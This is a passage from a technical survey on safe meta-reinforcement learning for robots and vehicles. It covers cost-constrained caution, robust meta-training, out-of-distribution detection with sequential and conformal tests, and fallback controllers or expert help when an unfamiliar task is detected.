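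One try has an expected cost of $0.2 \times 10 = 2$. A limit on the expected cost of each episode therefore prevents the robot from trying the shortcut with probability 1, but allows it to try with probability 1/2, for an expected cost of 1. If it did not try in the first episode, it can try with probability 1 in the second. Calculated from the start, the second episode's expected cost is also 1, because there is only a 1/2 chance that the robot has not already tried. A limit on the average over five episodes is looser, because one try adds only $2/5 = 0.4$ to the average. The robot can then take the shortcut with probability 1 in the first episode.

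These calculations average cost over the robot's belief. A stricter user might want the limit to hold on every possible task, including those where the shortcut is hazardous and a try always incurs a cost of 10. The probability that the robot first tries the shortcut in any given episode can then be at most 0.1. If the limit applies to the five-episode average instead, the probability that it tries the shortcut at all can be at most 0.5.

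| Limit of 1 on | Best plan | Expected extra return |
|---|---|---|
| Average over five episodes, averaged over the belief | Try at once | 4.0 |
| Each episode, averaged over the belief | Try with probability 0.5, otherwise in episode 2 | 3.6 |
| Average over five episodes, on every possible task | Try at once with probability 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Each episode, on every possible task | First try in each episode with probability 0.1 | 1.2 |
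| Actual cost of every episode | Never try | 0 |

A robot that never tries the shortcut is too cautious under the first four limits but right under the last, so judging its behaviour requires knowing exactly which constraint the user wants. Even papers by largely the same researchers use different constraints. Moeini and colleagues limit the expected cost of every episode, while the shielding method of Kwon and colleagues limits the average cost over episodes. But the shield compares an action's predicted cost with the budget left in the current episode, so it would discourage the shortcut in every episode, even though the stated objective allows the robot to try it.

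Even if the shortcut is safe, a robot that never takes it will still assign the hazard a probability of 0.2 after any number of episodes. That estimate comes from the training tasks and may be badly wrong in a new building. If only 1% of such shortcuts there are hazardous, trying one has an expected cost of 0.1, well within the budget, but the robot never makes the observation that could show its estimate is wrong.

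### Low cost and low return in experiments

Agents often earn poor returns on unfamiliar tasks, but most of the evidence for this does not involve caution. *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) describes a navigation experiment with goals on a circle, in which an agent overfitted to its training goals and failed to generalise to test goals they did not cover. The experiment measured adaptation to new goals and set no cost limit that could have made the agent cautious.

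In other experiments, MAML with a cost penalty had both low cost and low return on the velocity tasks. Plain MAML learned to run at new target speeds in the experiments of Xiong and colleagues, so the penalty may have caused the low return, but the set-ups differ too much to establish this. The velocity tasks were also in-distribution, so this result does not show caution on unfamiliar tasks.

Comparing A-Lag with Safe AD comes closer to a proper test, because A-Lag acts as an ordinary Safe AD agent when its penalty is zero. Kwon and colleagues found that A-Lag had a lower mean cost than Safe AD in all five environments and a lower final return in four. Three of the environments moved the goals and hazards from the centre to the edge. This is fair evidence that the penalty reduces return, but some of Safe AD's extra return may have come from episodes that exceeded the budget. Showing excessive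 caution would require a policy that achieved a higher return than A-Lag while staying within the budget.

Two further results are ambiguous in the same way. The Constrained Decision Transformer, a policy trained on recorded episodes, exceeded the budget least often but never found the dark-room goal, and it may simply have failed to learn the search. In one benchmark, the shield had both lower cost and lower return.

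SCARED used larger budgets to earn more on the shifted maps, so agents do not always collapse into caution on shifted tasks. It earned less at small budgets, as a sensible agent should. Collapse into caution is a plausible failure with several known mechanisms, but these experiments do not distinguish it from failure to learn or from a justified response to a small budget.

### Robust meta-training as remedy and source

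Robust meta-training prepares an agent for tasks that are rare or difficult under the training distribution, or for shifts in that distribution. It can make the agent more capable on such tasks, which reduces the need for caution, but it can also teach the agent to treat every task as hard.

Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023), in *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, maximise the average return over the worst share $\alpha$ of tasks, known as the conditional value at risk:

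$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[J_z(\pi) \,\big|\, J_z(\pi) \le v_\alpha\big],$$

where $v_\alpha$ is the return that a share $\alpha$ of tasks fall below. At $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero it becomes the return on the worst task. Greenberg and colleagues object to training for the worst task alone, because some bad outcomes are unavoidable, as in certain medical treatments, and a policy cannot improve them.

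The objective gives some protection against distribution shift. If an agent's average return on its worst 5% of training tasks is $R$, its average return is at least $R$ under any test distribution that makes no task more than 20 times as likely as in training. This guarantee does not cover tasks outside the training support.

The simplest version of the method trains only on the worst tasks in each batch. It failed to learn in every HalfCheetah environment, so its low returns there were not caused by caution. With varying body mass, its return on the worst 5% of tasks was 38, against 1,072 for ordinary VariBAD. The main method, RoML, learns which tasks give low returns and samples them more often. It raised the return on the worst tasks in all 18 experiments with simulated walkers, and on HalfCheetah with varying mass it reached 1,259. The average return also rose slightly in five of the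 experiments. Better results on hard tasks did not always require cautious behaviour. For example, a humanoid with a heavy body learned to lean forward so that gravity pulled it along.

In another experiment, the robust agent did become more careful. The agent has to reach a goal beyond an abyss, either over a short bridge that rain makes slippery or by a longer, safe path. VariBAD learned to take the bridge and occasionally fell, while RoML, trained for the worst 1% of tasks, took the long path. Rain affects the agent only on the bridge, so an agent that always takes the long path never finds out whether it is raining. Likewise, a delivery robot that always avoids the shortcut never finds out whether it is hazardous. If hazards reduce return and 20% of shortcuts are hazardous, then for $\alpha$ of 0.2 or less, the worst fraction $\alpha$ of tasks for a robot that tries the shortcut can consist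 entirely of hazardous ones. Training then gives no weight to what the robot would gain on the other 80%.

The long path may not be excessive caution, since RoML's average return was still competitive. The experiment also had no separate cost or budget, and its return does not distinguish safe failures from harmful ones. An agent loses 1/32 of a point for each step far from the goal and an episode lasts 32 steps, so an agent that stands still far from the goal loses about as much as one that falls into the abyss.

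Later work has mainly tried to reduce the computation needed to select hard tasks. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (2025) uses a model to predict task difficulty. On HalfCheetah with varying mass, its tail return was over 9% higher than with ordinary training, and its average return was about 10% higher than RoML's. *Fast and Robust* (2025) follows the same approach and adds diversity among the selected tasks. It cites damage to robots and road accidents as reasons to care about the worst cases. However, the earlier paper's gains over RoML are in return, and a higher return does not imply fewer violations.

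*Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Ajay, Gupta et al., 2022) addresses shifts more directly. Its method, DiAMetR, trains several agents, each for the worst task distribution within some distance $\varepsilon$ of the training distribution. For shifts beyond the support of the training distribution, it learns a model of the training tasks and uses it to generate new ones. The stated aim is to minimise regret, the gap between the best possible return on a task and the agent's own, which gives no extra weight to tasks on which no agent could do well. However, the algorithm searches for tasks with low return, and this is equivalent to searching for high regret only if the best possible return is equal on all tasks. Under a cost budget, the best possible return often differs between tasks, because it is low on a map whose only route is dangerous.

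Ajay and colleagues also analyse a simple search problem in which an agent visits one possible goal per episode until it finds the right one. If the goal distribution is known, the best agent visits each goal with a probability proportional to the square root of that goal's probability. Suppose there are 20 near goals and 80 far ones, and 1% of training tasks have a far goal. A total variation shift of 0.3 raises the share of far goals to 31%. Their formulas give the following average search times for an ordinary agent and for one trained to withstand that shift.

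| Agent | Episodes to find a near goal | Episodes to find a far goal | Average, 1% far | Average, 31% far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24 | 478 | 29 | 165 |
| Robust | 47 | 140 | 48 | 76 |

The robust agent searches more widely, so it takes about twice as long to find a nearby goal. It earns less return on familiar tasks without avoiding any danger. In a room with hidden obstacles, its wider search could even lead to more collisions.

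In simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, DiAMetR matched or beat the meta-learning methods RL², VariBAD and HyperX, and its advantage grew with the size of the shift. In the navigation tasks, for instance, training targets lay up to 0.5 units from the start and test targets up to 0.7. An agent trained for the largest shift did worse when the actual shift was small, and Ajay and colleagues call its behaviour conservative. But they also say that their objective encourages broader exploration, not more conservative action. The two statements are consistent if "conservative" means preparing for too many tasks, as in the search example. The experiments measured reward and had no cost limit, so they don't show that the agent avoided actions it wrongly believed to be dangerous.

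DiAMetR chooses among its agents by comparing their returns on tasks from the test distribution, over 250 runs of one or two episodes each. This can correct a level of robustness that is too high or too low, but it needs many tasks from the same shifted distribution, and a robot in one building has only one task. With a cost budget, the selection would also need to consider cost, or it could favour an agent that earns more by exceeding the budget. *RobustRLlib* (2026) offers a model for measuring reward and cost together. It tests 17 robust algorithms, including safe ones that must earn reward while meeting cost constraints, under several kinds of shift.

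## Detecting that a task is unfamiliar

Robust meta-training prepares an agent for shifts that its developers foresaw. For other shifts, the agent or a separate monitor has to detect that the task is unlike the training tasks, preferably before much harm occurs. The task belief does not provide this warning, so a detector needs other signals.

### What a detector can measure

Low entropy of the task belief is not a reliable sign that a task is familiar. In the braking example, entropy falls to 0.06 bits after eight average readings on ice. After eight average readings on the training road that allows 6 m/s², the agent has a belief of 73% and an entropy of 0.84 bits. A monitor that raised an alarm at high entropy would therefore flag the familiar road and miss the ice.

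A better signal is surprise, which Bayes' rule computes in passing. The denominator of the rule is the probability that the current belief gave to the latest observation, and surprise is its negative logarithm:

$$-\ln \sum_{z} b_t(z)\, O_z(o_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t).$$

A run of high values means the tasks the agent considers likely keep predicting the observations badly. The agent's belief does not store these values, so Li and colleagues' safety value is the same whether the observations fitted well or badly.

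Most trained agents have no exact probabilities, so detectors use the prediction errors of a learned model. The detector PEDM (Haider et al., 2023) trains an ensemble of networks to predict the next state from the current state and action. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) implements a version in which each network samples several possible next states, and the score is the squared distance from the actual next state to the nearest sample. A model of rewards or costs can supply a score in the same way.

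Another common signal is disagreement within an ensemble. If $M$ networks predict the next states $\hat{s}^{(1)}, \dots, \hat{s}^{(M)}$ with mean $\bar{s}$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \big\| \hat{s}^{(m)} - \bar{s} \big\|^2.$$

This formula does not use the actual next state. On ice, the car's speed and brake pressure are familiar inputs, so the networks may all predict a deceleration between 6 and 8 m/s². Their disagreement then stays low until the car slides into states it never reached in training. Wang and colleagues point out the same weakness in their example with expert recordings, where every network learns to predict success for every action. The networks therefore never disagree, although most guesses on a new task fail.

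A detector can also measure how far the encoder's task vector is from the vectors of the training tasks. *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Flow-Based Task Inference and Adaptive Correction* (2026) describes how FOCAL, a method that learns from recordings, trains its encoder to cluster similar tasks and push different ones apart. That objective covers only training tasks and does not determine where the encoder places an unfamiliar one. If the vector encodes a belief over the two training roads, the vector for ice is almost the same as the one for the 6 m/s² road, so the distance is close to zero.

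### A sequential test on the icy road

One surprising reading proves little when the sensor is noisy, so a good detector accumulates evidence. Suppose for now that it knows what the unfamiliar task would look like. It can then compare this alternative with the nearest training task by adding up log-likelihood ratios,

$$\Lambda_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{O_{\text{new}}(o_i)}{O_{\text{near}}(o_i)},$$

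and raise an alarm when $\Lambda_n$ reaches a threshold $h$. This is a one-sided form of Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. On the nearest training task, the ratio $e^{\Lambda_n}$ has a mean of 1 after any number of readings, and the probability that it ever reaches $e^h$ is at most $e^{-h}$. A threshold of 6.9 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to about one in a thousand, however long the car drives.

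With a noise level of 4, a reading $y$ adds $1 - y/4$ to the sum for "2" over "6". The average reading on ice is 2, which adds 0.5 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm), so the test needs about $6.9/0.5 \approx 14$ readings to trigger the alarm. The agent's belief in the wrong road passes 99% after eight readings, so the agent is confident and wrong for about six readings before the alarm sounds. With a noise level of 1, a typical reading on ice adds 8 nats, so the same reading that makes the agent confident also triggers the alarm.

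The plain sum works badly if the road changes during the drive. On the 6 m/s² road each reading lowers it by 0.5 on average. After 100 such readings it stands near −50, and the car would then need about 114 readings on ice to reach the threshold. The cumulative-sum method, CUSUM, resets every negative sum to zero:

$$g_n = \max\Big(0,\ g_{n-1} + \ln \frac{O_{\text{new}}(o_n)}{O_{\text{near}}(o_n)}\Big).$$

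The reset keeps the detection delay near 14 readings no matter when the ice begins. It also makes a false alarm certain on a long enough drive, but with $h = 6.9$ the average time before one is at least 1,000 readings.

### Cost before the alarm

In practice, the designer of a detector doesn't know what the unfamiliar task will look like. If the detector is set for a grip of 5 m/s² when the true value is 2, each reading on ice adds only 0.22 to the sum, and the alarm takes about 32 readings. If it is set for an unusually good grip of 10 m/s², the sum falls on ice and the alarm practically never comes. One hedge is to divide the detector's weight equally among ten candidates, including the right one. This lowers the starting evidence for the right candidate by $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats, which delays the alarm by about five readings.

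Simpler detectors use no alternative hypothesis and raise an alarm when a single reading is too far from the prediction. With a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand per reading, such a detector raises an alarm on about 1.1% of readings on ice, so it takes 91 readings on average to raise the first one.

For safety, the delay matters because of the harm that occurs in the meantime. If each step on the new task has the same expected cost $\bar{c}$, and the alarm comes after $N$ steps, then

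$$\mathbb{E}[\text{cost before the alarm}] = \bar{c}\; \mathbb{E}[N].$$

Suppose the car meets one obstacle for every ten readings and hits it each time, because it starts to brake too late.

| Detector | Average readings before alarm | Expected collisions before alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Knows that the alternative is 2 m/s² | 14 | 1.4 |
| Ten candidates, one of them right | 18 | 1.8 |
| Assumes 5 m/s² | 32 | 3.2 |
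| Judges each reading separately | 91 | 9.1 |
| Assumes 10 m/s² | Practically never | No limit |

All these detectors monitor only the brakes. A detector that also monitored collisions would raise an alarm at the first one, because on the training roads a car that starts to brake 12 m before an obstacle never hits it.

### Filters that keep only familiar experience

Some methods measure unfamiliarity so that they can ignore unfamiliar data. IDAQ, by Wang and colleagues, ignores episodes based on an agent's wrong guesses about the task, which could otherwise distort the output of an encoder trained on expert demonstrations.

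In IDAQ, the agent first runs a set of reference episodes on the new task, drawing a task hypothesis from its prior for each one. IDAQ scores the uncertainty of every episode and sets a threshold that separates the lowest $k$ percent of scores from the rest. Only episodes below the threshold enter the context. The agent then repeatedly draws a hypothesis from its updated belief, runs an episode, and keeps the episode if its score is below the threshold.

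Wang and colleagues tried prediction error, ensemble disagreement and the negative of the return as scores. The return-based score worked best overall, because an agent trained on good recordings usually does badly in situations the recordings don't cover. On 50 sets of tasks for a simulated robot arm, IDAQ averaged 0.73 of expert performance. FOCAL, which uses the same type of training but no filter, reached 0.53 from its own experience and 0.67 with expert recordings of the test task. Ensemble disagreement was a poor filter. In a simple navigation task, the agent's return was −21.3 with ensemble disagreement, −15.4 with no filter and −5.1 with the return-based score.

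These test tasks came from the training distribution. On a task from outside it, IDAQ's filter can discard the evidence that the task is new, because its threshold is relative, so some reference episodes always pass, however unusual they all are. Suppose each brake test on ice counts as an episode, and the filter keeps the quarter of readings closest to 6 m/s². The accepted readings lie between about 3.9 and 8.1 and average 5.7, so they look like ordinary readings from the 6 m/s² road. A detector given only these readings would not flag the task as unfamiliar.

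Another weakness of the return-based score under a cost budget is that it ignores cost, so an episode with a high return and many collisions counts as familiar. The filter may also discard an episode in which a collision stopped the robot early, and the agent then loses its record of where the danger was.

In *Cost-aware Offline Safe Meta Reinforcement Learning with Robust In-Distribution Online Task Adaptation*, Guan, Xue and colleagues (2024) use cost when inferring the task and restrict adaptation to in-distribution experience. According to Moeini and colleagues, the encoder learns to tell tasks apart by their safety constraints, using relabelled costs. Relabelling presumably lets the encoder compare the same movements under different cost functions, so that it can't identify a task merely from the places that appear in a recording. The published code trains a separate cost model for each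 task and uses only two or three training tasks per environment.

Such an encoder can recognise a cost function from training but has trouble with an unfamiliar one. If the selection treats an unexpected cost as a mismatch, it removes the collision from the context. If it ignores costs, the collision stays, but the encoder can match it only to the two or three known tasks.

An agent can use both a filter and a detector if the detector receives the unfiltered experience and uses a fixed threshold from training. In Wang and colleagues' example with ten tasks, one failed guess is normal, but failures with all ten actions would prove that the task is new. IDAQ would not detect this, because all ten returns of zero would equal the threshold and pass the filter.

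CSRO, a baseline in the paper on flow-based task inference, reduces the mismatch differently. It trains the encoder to depend less on the policy that produced a recording, and it acts randomly at first on a new task. In the dark room, random steps would cause about nine collisions per episode, so acting randomly conflicts with a small collision budget.

### Error rates on benchmarks

Early benchmarks changed the environment in simple ways. In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) altered physical parameters or corrupted images and compared three uncertainty methods. Ensembles detected the changes best. Haider and colleagues then tested PEDM on four simulated control tasks with changes such as different gravity or scaled velocities. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis,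 Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) report that PEDM beat the other detectors on nearly all of these tasks and tied with an older method on noisy observations.

Nasvytis and colleagues object that real faults persist. Dirt on a camera lens distorts every image in the same way, while most benchmarks add fresh random noise at each step. They therefore generate noise in which each value depends on an earlier one, for example

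$$Y_t = 0.95\, Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

and add it either to the observations or to the state itself. The leading detectors failed to identify such anomalies, which may barely change a one-step prediction error. Nasvytis and colleagues' own detector, DEXTER, computes many statistics of the recent observations, including their correlation over time, and looks for unusual combinations. It detected the anomalies reliably, and accumulating its scores with CUSUM significantly shortened the delay.

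*OOD-RL-Bench* provides detailed error rates from 2026, but only for one simulated task, LunarLander, in which an agent lands a spacecraft with three engines. Mittag and colleagues fitted eight detectors to 30 normal runs, then tested them on nine kinds of anomaly, with 20 runs for each kind. These runs lasted up to 500 steps, and the anomaly was introduced at step 166. The main measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance. The false-alarm rate below is the share of normal steps that score above a threshold that catches 95% of anomalous steps. Each row gives the detector with the highest AUROC. The delay uses that detector's own preset threshold and can't exceed 334 steps.

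| Anomaly | Best detector | AUROC | False-alarm rate | Mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Stuck engine control | Density estimate | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Larger movements per step | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Gradually larger movements | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Delayed observations | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Larger movements only with main engine | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

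Sensor faults are easy to detect, but changed dynamics are much harder. Even the 17% false-alarm rate would mean alarms on about 57 of 334 normal steps. Smaller changes are also harder to detect. PEDM's AUROC was 0.927 when the injected fault multiplied each movement by 2.2, but only 0.608 when the factor was 1.15.

PEDM's long delays come largely from its threshold, which is the highest score on held-out normal data. For the larger movements, the detector based on time-series features had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.899 but raised its alarm after 27 steps, compared with 297 for PEDM. If the altered dynamics caused one unit of cost every 50 steps, the agent would incur about 0.5 units before the alarm with this detector and about 6 with PEDM.

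CUSUM had an average AUROC of 0.495, no better than chance. This doesn't contradict Nasvytis and colleagues, because CUSUM adds up other scores and works only if those scores are informative. Another detector, which measures how quickly nearby trajectories diverge, had an AUROC of 0.812 for separating early from late steps in runs without anomalies, because its score rises during an episode. Mittag and colleagues therefore compare anomalous and normal runs at the same time steps, which reduces the detector's average AUROC across the anomalies from 0.901 to 0.539.

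The benchmark uses an agent trained on one task. A meta-trained agent encounters many kinds of normal dynamics, so its detector must accept new tasks from the training distribution and flag tasks from outside it. That is probably harder, and these error rates do not measure it.

### What conformal thresholds need

Conformal methods set a threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate and without a model of how the scores are distributed. A developer runs the finished agent on $n$ held-out tasks from the training distribution and records one score per task, such as the highest surprise during the run. If a new task has the score $s$, its p-value is

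$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1},$$

and the detector raises an alarm when $p \le \alpha$. The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the $n+1$ scores is equally likely. This holds if the new task comes from the same distribution as the calibration tasks and the agent adapts to all of them in the same way. The chance of a false alarm is then at most $\alpha$.

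With $n$ calibration tasks, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so a false-alarm rate of 1% takes at least 99 tasks. With three tasks, as in most of Guan and colleagues' environments, the p-value could not fall below 25%. Extra steps on the same task don't help much, because they share the same dynamics and depend on one another. The calibration runs must also include the agent's own failed guesses, because a detector calibrated on expert recordings would flag ordinary exploration as a new task.

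Repeated checks weaken a detector's guarantee on false alarms. A detector that tests each of 50 episodes at the 1% level may raise a false alarm in up to half of all runs on familiar tasks. Using one score for the whole run avoids this, as does a sequential test that limits the false alarm rate across all steps combined.

A conformal detector's guarantee on false alarms concerns familiar tasks, so it holds even though exchangeability fails on OOD tasks. It does not cover missed or late alarms. The strictest conformal rule raises an alarm only when a score exceeds every calibration score, and PEDM's similar threshold led to an average delay of 272 steps out of 334. A conformal upper bound on cost is more vulnerable to OOD tasks, because it guarantees safety only on tasks like the calibration tasks. Mittag and colleagues cite 2025 work by Prashant and colleagues that combines a learned transition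 model with conformal-style guarantees to detect unfamiliar transitions.

### Harmless, hidden and cost-only shifts

Detectors measure how unusual a task is, not how dangerous it is. A road that allows braking at 12 m/s² is as far from the 8 m/s² training road as the ice is from the 6 m/s² road, again 0.5 nats per reading. An idealised test would raise the alarm after about 14 readings in both cases. Yet the car stops within 6 m on the 12 m/s² road and needs 36 m on ice. An alarm that triggers cautious behaviour on the better road reduces return without improving safety.

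Other shifts can be detected only in the situations where they are dangerous. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, PEDM never raised an alarm when the dynamics changed only while the main engine fired. Suppose the road is icy on one bend, and one reading in 50 comes from there. The test then needs about 700 readings, 14 of them from the bend. Driving there less often delays the alarm but does not reduce the expected harm before it, because the agent still has to pass the bend about 14 times.

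The shifted dark room is more favourable because the centre of the map also provides evidence. If obstacles were placed independently, about half of the inner cells would contain one on training maps and 16% on test maps, compared with 16% and 43% of the outer cells. A test using both distributions would gain about 0.24 nats from each new inner cell and 0.20 from each new outer cell. It would reach the threshold of 6.9 after roughly 29 inner cells and four or five collisions, or after 34 outer cells and about 15 collisions. An agent with a budget of 5 might therefore notice the shift in time if it first explored near the start, where it would find fewer obstacles than in training.

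PEDM and similar detectors cannot detect a change in the cost function alone, as with the walking robot whose speed limit drops, however accurate their models are. Nasvytis and colleagues define anomalies in observations and in transitions, and none of the nine anomalies in *OOD-RL-Bench* changes the reward or the cost. The error rates they report therefore don't measure how well detectors handle this kind of shift.

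Detecting a change in costs requires a model of cost, and the delay depends on how rare costs were in training. If no training task ever produced a cost at the robot's current speed, the first cost is conclusive. If costs occurred by chance on 1% of steps and now occur on 10%, each step provides an average of 0.14 nats of evidence. An ideal test then needs about 48 steps, during which the robot incurs nearly five units of cost. If the rate rises only to 5%, the test needs about 167 steps, and the robot incurs more than eight units. The smaller increase therefore causes more total harm before the alarm, even though it causes less per step. This assumes that the agent observes costs as they occur, but someone may report an injury or a worn part only after the run.

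## Switching to a conservative policy or asking for help

An alarm prevents harm only if something changes in response. The usual response is to hand control to a fallback policy, which may be a simple program, a second trained policy or a person. This approach depends on four conditions. The alarm must come while the harm is still avoidable, and the fallback must be safe when started from the state the agent has reached by then. The fallback's safety must not depend on the same training distribution as the agent's. The agent must also be able to regain control, because otherwise a single false alarm would end its usefulness.

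### The premises in three machines

How well the premises hold depends on the machine.

| Premise | Ground robot that can stop | Aircraft in flight | Insulin controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm in time | Before the stopping distance runs out | While there is height left to recover | Hours ahead, because nobody can remove injected insulin |
| Safe from the state reached | Usually, but not on a railway crossing | Only with enough speed and height | Depends on blood sugar and on insulin still acting |
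| Independent of training | Brakes need no learned policy, but stopping distance depends on grip | Depends on a model of the airframe, which damage can invalidate | A preset dose fits the patient's usual needs, not an illness |
| Control can return | Yes, but a parked robot learns little | Yes, and the flight keeps producing data | Yes, but blood sugar responds slowly |

Even a vehicle that can stop may get the alarm too late. The car in the braking example needs 36 m to stop on ice from 12 m/s. If the alarm comes 20 m before an obstacle, the car still hits it at 8 m/s under full braking.

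An aircraft can't safely stop in mid-air, so its fallback policy has to keep it flying. Suppose the aircraft is diving at 45° and 100 m/s, and the fallback pulls out along an arc with a radius of 500 m. The aircraft loses about 146 m of height during the manoeuvre, plus 71 m for each second before it begins. From 500 m above the ground, the fallback must take over within five seconds. A detector with an average delay of three seconds could still often miss that deadline.

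Choosing a safe fallback is harder for the insulin controller, because giving less insulin is not always safer. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, but a patient with type 1 diabetes who gets none can become seriously ill within hours. Illness may raise the patient's need for insulin, and heavy exercise may lower it. Both could trigger the same alarm, but they require opposite changes in dose. Switching to the preset dose may then be worse than keeping the controller on.

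### Verified and learned controllers

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed for control software in the 1990s, pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple backup that engineers can prove safe. The proof covers a set of recoverable states, from which the backup keeps the system out of danger. A decision module switches to the backup if the system could leave this set before the next check.

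For a car at speed $v$ that checks every $\Delta$ seconds and does not accelerate between checks, the backup has to take over once the distance $x$ to an obstacle satisfies

$$x \le v\Delta + \frac{v^2}{2a_{\min}},$$

where $a_{\min}$ is the weakest deceleration the proof allows for. At 12 m/s, with two checks per second, the car switches 18 m before the obstacle if $a_{\min}$ is 6 m/s², and 42 m before it if $a_{\min}$ is 2 m/s². An engineer who assumes 6 m/s² makes the same mistake about ice as the trained agent, although a written assumption is easier to question than a trained network. Assuming 2 m/s² covers the ice but makes the car brake much earlier on every road.

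The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a similar design by Musau and colleagues, which wraps a reinforcement learning controller in switching logic that calculates in real time which states the system could soon reach. The review also covers FORTRESS, which uses foundation models (large general-purpose networks) to generate fallbacks during operation. FORTRESS accepts a new fallback as safe if it is not close to a known failure, so it offers little protection against unrecorded kinds of failure.

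When no verified backup exists, developers can train a backup policy. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains a task policy only for reward and a recovery policy only for safety. As in the later work of Luo and colleagues, the recovery policy takes over when a safety critic rates a proposed action as too risky. The critic and the recovery policy first learn from recordings of violations that the developers produce on purpose, for instance by steering the agent into obstacles.

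The method achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method in six simulated domains, and three times as many on a physical surgical robot. These agents were not meta-trained, and they learned each task in the environment where the recordings came from. In most domains, the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred. The critic had therefore detected the danger, but either too late or in a situation the recovery policy could not handle. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, because the same detection could be used to call a human. That would help only if the human had time to react, and an agent moving at 12 m/s travels 18 m during a reaction time of 1.5 seconds.

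A poor recovery policy can do more harm than having no fallback. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), a simulated two-legged walker fell roughly three times as many times during training with weak recovery controllers as it did with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and no recovery controller. Developers therefore need to test the fallback from the states in which it will take over, not only from ordinary starting positions.

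*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, a 2026 paper on power grids, describes a grid controller that switches from the agent to an optimisation solver when the agent's uncertainty is high. The solver does not depend on a learned policy. The designers set the uncertainty threshold so that the solver takes over in a chosen share of the held-out states where the agent did clearly worse than a reference policy. This limits missed alarms on those states but not on new kinds of states, and it does not limit false alarms.

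### Returning to a known baseline

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) applies the fallback to single actions. Its method, SPIBB, trains a new policy on data collected by an existing baseline policy. If an action appears fewer than $N_\wedge$ times in a given state, the new policy copies the baseline's probability of taking it, and it optimises the probabilities of the other actions.

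Suppose the baseline chooses among four actions with probabilities of 10%, 40%, 30% and 20%, and the recordings contain too few examples of the first two. SPIBB keeps the 10% and 40%, then gives the remaining 50% to whichever of the other two actions has the higher estimated return. With high probability, the new policy earns at least the baseline's return minus a small error. In a 5×5 gridworld, ordinary training on recordings produced disastrous policies fairly often, while even the worst 1% of runs with a more flexible version of SPIBB beat the baseline on average.

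This guarantee covers return but not cost, so a safe version would also need a baseline that meets the cost limit. The policies were not meta-trained, and the theory assumes recordings from the environment where the policy will run. Recordings from other tasks could make the method unreliable. For example, the icy-road agent has braked from 12 m/s many times on its training roads, so the count for that action is high and SPIBB would not fall back on the baseline.

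Counting only experience from the new task avoids this error but takes time. With $N_\wedge = 10$, an agent in the dark room would need 3,240 steps to free all four moves in all 81 cells, more than twice the 1,500 steps SCARED gets on a map. Some moves might never become free, because a move's count stays at zero if the baseline never takes it.

### Asking an expert

An expert can supply knowledge the agent didn't learn in training, but the agent has to ask in time. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in the video game CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the far right, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. The test levels placed the coin elsewhere. The agent could ask for an action from an expert, another agent trained on the test levels.

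Asking for help improved performance even when the agent rarely asked. But when the agent asked because it was uncertain about its next action, most requests came at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random at the same overall rate worked significantly better. Asking when a detector flagged unusual observations worked, at best, about as well as asking at random.

Trinh and colleagues then trained two policies on the test levels to decide when to ask for help, to estimate how well such a policy could do. The one that received the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The one that received the agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it was not, and tended to ask near ledges. The internal features apparently did not represent the coin. A detector that relies on such features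 could likewise miss a new kind of hazard if nothing in training made that hazard relevant to reward or cost.

The pattern also appears in a larger benchmark. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when an expert should take over from the agent, or novice, and when the agent should take control back. They tested these methods in 19 environments, including grid navigation, video games and simulated robot arms. Each step under expert control subtracts $\alpha\bar{R}$ from the reward, where $\bar{R}$ is the expert's average reward per step and $\alpha$ ranges up to 1. At $\alpha = 1$, leaving everything to the expert gives a total reward of about zero.

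No method was best in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and asking at random was one of the strong methods. In 10 environments, policies trained with access to the expert and the test tasks did substantially better, so the simple triggers were missing useful opportunities. Danesh and colleagues choose a threshold without that access by simulating the handover on the training tasks, with a deliberately undertrained agent as the novice and the real novice as the expert. This mostly worked, but it requires an estimate of how badly the real novice will do on the test tasks.

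Neither benchmark used meta-trained agents or a cost budget. The experts were programs that could answer at every step, whereas a human supervisor may be slow, tired or busy with another robot.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives a stronger theoretical result, but it also makes stronger assumptions. It studies an agent that starts with no knowledge in a world where some mistakes are permanent. If one of two unfamiliar actions leads to lasting success and the other to lasting disaster, the agent cannot tell them apart without help. It can therefore ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current state.

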